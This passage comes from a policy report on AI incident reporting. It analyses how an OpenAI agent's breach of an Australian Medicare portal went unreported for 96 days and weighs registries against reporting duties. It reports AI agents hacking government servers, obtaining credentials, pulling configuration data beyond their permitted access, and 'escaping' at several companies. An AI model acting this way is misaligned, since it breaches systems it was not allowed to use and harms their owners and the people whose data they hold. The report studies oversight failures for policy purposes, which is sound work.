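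Even then, officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on September 22, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. The briefing came 96 days after June 18. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24.

| Stage | Length | What could have shortened it |
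|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 55 days | Regular searches of agents' logs |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | A duty to notify victims before the investigation is finished |
| From the email to the briefing | 12 days | A direct contact in the Australian government |

For about five weeks, from August 12 to September 15, OpenAI knew of a flaw in an Australian government server that the government hadn't confirmed. Other people could have found the flaw during that delay. By luck, the server held mostly harmless statistics. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor".

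Australia also dealt with OpenAI for weeks without knowing it had been a victim. Marles traveled to California in early September to discuss cooperation with AI companies and met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman didn't mention the breach, according to reporting by The Guardian cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach about three weeks earlier, but that doesn't establish that Altman himself knew about it.

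The information officials received was incomplete. In its September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had obtained credentials, but it later said publicly that the model had done so. On September 24, Marles said that the agents had used three other Australian sites only as a member of the public might. Four days later, OpenAI reported that the agents had also retrieved configuration data from systems in New South Wales and Victoria, and said it was unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible. Hurried reports would also have contained such mistakes, but officials would have had more time to find them.

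OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, abandoned that defense at a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

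A country that doesn't host the developer has fewer ways to get information. California could subpoena OpenAI's records, whereas Australia relied largely on what the company chose to send. Altman declined to appear at the Australian inquiry and sent Kwon instead. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). Hosting the developer doesn't guarantee safety, though. According to press accounts cited in MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, OpenAI's models also affected the US Department of Commerce (CAISI's parent department), the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

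A register of models on sale in Australia would have omitted this model, because OpenAI never offered it there. If an American registry had shared its entries with allies, Australian officials might have learned that the model existed, but not that one of its agents had accessed a government server. The useful part of a registry would have been the contact details, provided that OpenAI and the government could each use them to reach the other. A monitored government address for urgent notices would have let OpenAI avoid most of the last 12 days of delay.

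Incident reporting rules would address the other 84 days. Under the federal reporting bill's seven-day deadline, Washington would have learned of the breach by about August 19, if the breach had met the bill's thresholds. Australia would still have needed Washington to pass the news on. A duty to tell the victim directly, in any country, would avoid that step. It also wouldn't require anyone to decide first whether the model was frontier or released, or whether the damage counted as catastrophic.

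In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. Those laws apply whether or not anyone has registered the model. But prosecutors must hear about a break-in before they can act, and Australia's own systems failed to detect the Medicare breach.

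### How much three cases can prove

These incidents are not independent, because OpenAI's models caused two of them and its staff found the Medicare breach when the Hugging Face attack prompted them to search their old records. The incidents may also be atypical. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and California's complaint mentions dozens more. This section would also miss any incident that a company failed to find or did not disclose, and any that an official with the right information quietly prevented.

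Much of the evidence comes from parties with a stake in these cases. OpenAI wrote the fullest account of its own failures and chose the week that outside investigators examined. California wrote its account as a plaintiff, and the US government's evidence against Fable 5 has never appeared in writing. The dates are fairly reliable because several parties confirm many of them, but the explanations of people's motives are much less reliable.

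Knowing what happened in July also makes the late-May behavior stand out as a warning sign. OpenAI's later review covered billions of agent runs, and a reporting rule broad enough to catch the May events might have sent officials a great many reports of events that led to nothing. Nobody has measured how many, so the argument that an early report would have prevented the attack is plausible but untested.

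None of these cases tested the central argument for a registry, which is that a government can't stop a model it doesn't know exists. In June officials stopped two models they already knew about. In July OpenAI shut down its research model without an order, and by September the Medicare agent had long since finished its task. All three cases also concerned hacking, so they are a poor guide to the harm a twelve-week delay would cause if an unreleased model had helped someone make a pathogen.
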